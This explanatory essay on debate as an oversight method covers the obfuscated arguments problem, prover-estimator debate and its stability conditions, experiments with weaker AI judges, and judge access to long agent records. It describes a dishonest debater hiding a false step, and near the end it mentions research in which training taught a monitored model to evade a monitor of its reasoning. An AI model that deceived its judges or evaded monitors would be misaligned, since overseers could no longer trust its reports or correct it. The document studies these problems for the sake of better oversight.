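A dishonest A can hide its mistake if it doesn't write out every step. Suppose x is the product of two huge prime numbers. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten statements is false, but B can't tell which and loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

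*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives B an easier job. A, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and B, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. A then picks a claim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down the same way. A human judges the last claim. In the simplest case, one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, so B gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim A challenges is probably true, so B's estimate is off by only 0.1 and A gains little.

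B can therefore win without finding the flaw. The theorem, which the researchers corrected in July 2026 after finding an error, guarantees that an honest B wins on average with computing comparable to A's. An honest A wins if it can answer all its own smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, flaws in a few of them don't change the majority, and ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

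The claim that an agent never broke a rule is less stable, because one bad step makes it false. Suppose A divides a run of 128 steps in half seven times and claims at each stage that both halves are clean. Then ρ = 2, and the theorem guarantees an honest A a payoff of only 1/2⁸ = 1/256. To keep a dishonest A's gains below that, the bound on B's computing includes a factor of more than 65,000, even though A could have written out all 128 steps. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects A even when A is right. In the expense run, this would push an honest agent to provide stronger evidence, such as the folder's log of sharing changes.

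### Experiments with weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. In the comparison condition, the stronger model argued for its own answer and no critic replied. The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 changed when the stronger model also served as the critic.

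| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the third pair was 7.3 points. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they treat this explanation of why some pairs improved as a hypothesis. Where debate helped, it reduced the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and left the false negative rate roughly unchanged. A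 single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so later rounds of argument were not worth running.

Under this explanation, a critic shouldn't help a judge that is the same model and has the same evidence. But a critic that has read the whole run could still help a judge that has read only a tenth of it. Earlier experiments support this. Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped judges more when they couldn't see the passage they were answering questions about than when they could. Some of the gain probably came from debaters quoting the passage. A judge of a truncated run is also missing relevant text, but these experiments used short questions and answers, not agent runs.

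*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debater the same, varied the judge, and measured each judge's accuracy beforehand. People corrected their judgments through debate but weaker models did not, so a weaker model may be a poor substitute for a human judge.

### More compute, hindsight and rereading

A defender of the equal-ability argument can reply that the judge has hindsight, which the agent lacked at step 47. If the agent compacted its context, it never saw the whole run at once, but a judge with the saved record might. The judge can also read the record several times, looking for a different kind of fault each time, and still spend less on input than the agent did.

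Finding one fault can also take less work than completing the run. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct code change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. In their test, the reviewer caught a large share of the known serious problems using a small fraction of the coder's tokens. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But the test included only problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many problems both reviewers missed.

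All of these advantages depend on how much the judge can access. With the full record and a snapshot of the environment, it can have more evidence than the agent had at any point in the run. A judge that sees only a tenth of the record has less evidence than the agent had for most of the run.

A judge with full access to the record may still use it poorly. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), which studies failures in long agent runs, notes that larger context windows don't necessarily make the logs easier to analyze. An agent in training can also adapt to its judge. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* describes research in which one model monitored another's written reasoning, and training could teach the monitored model to evade the monitor. For the expense run, the folder's sharing log is safer evidence than the agent's explanation, because the agent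 doesn't write the log.
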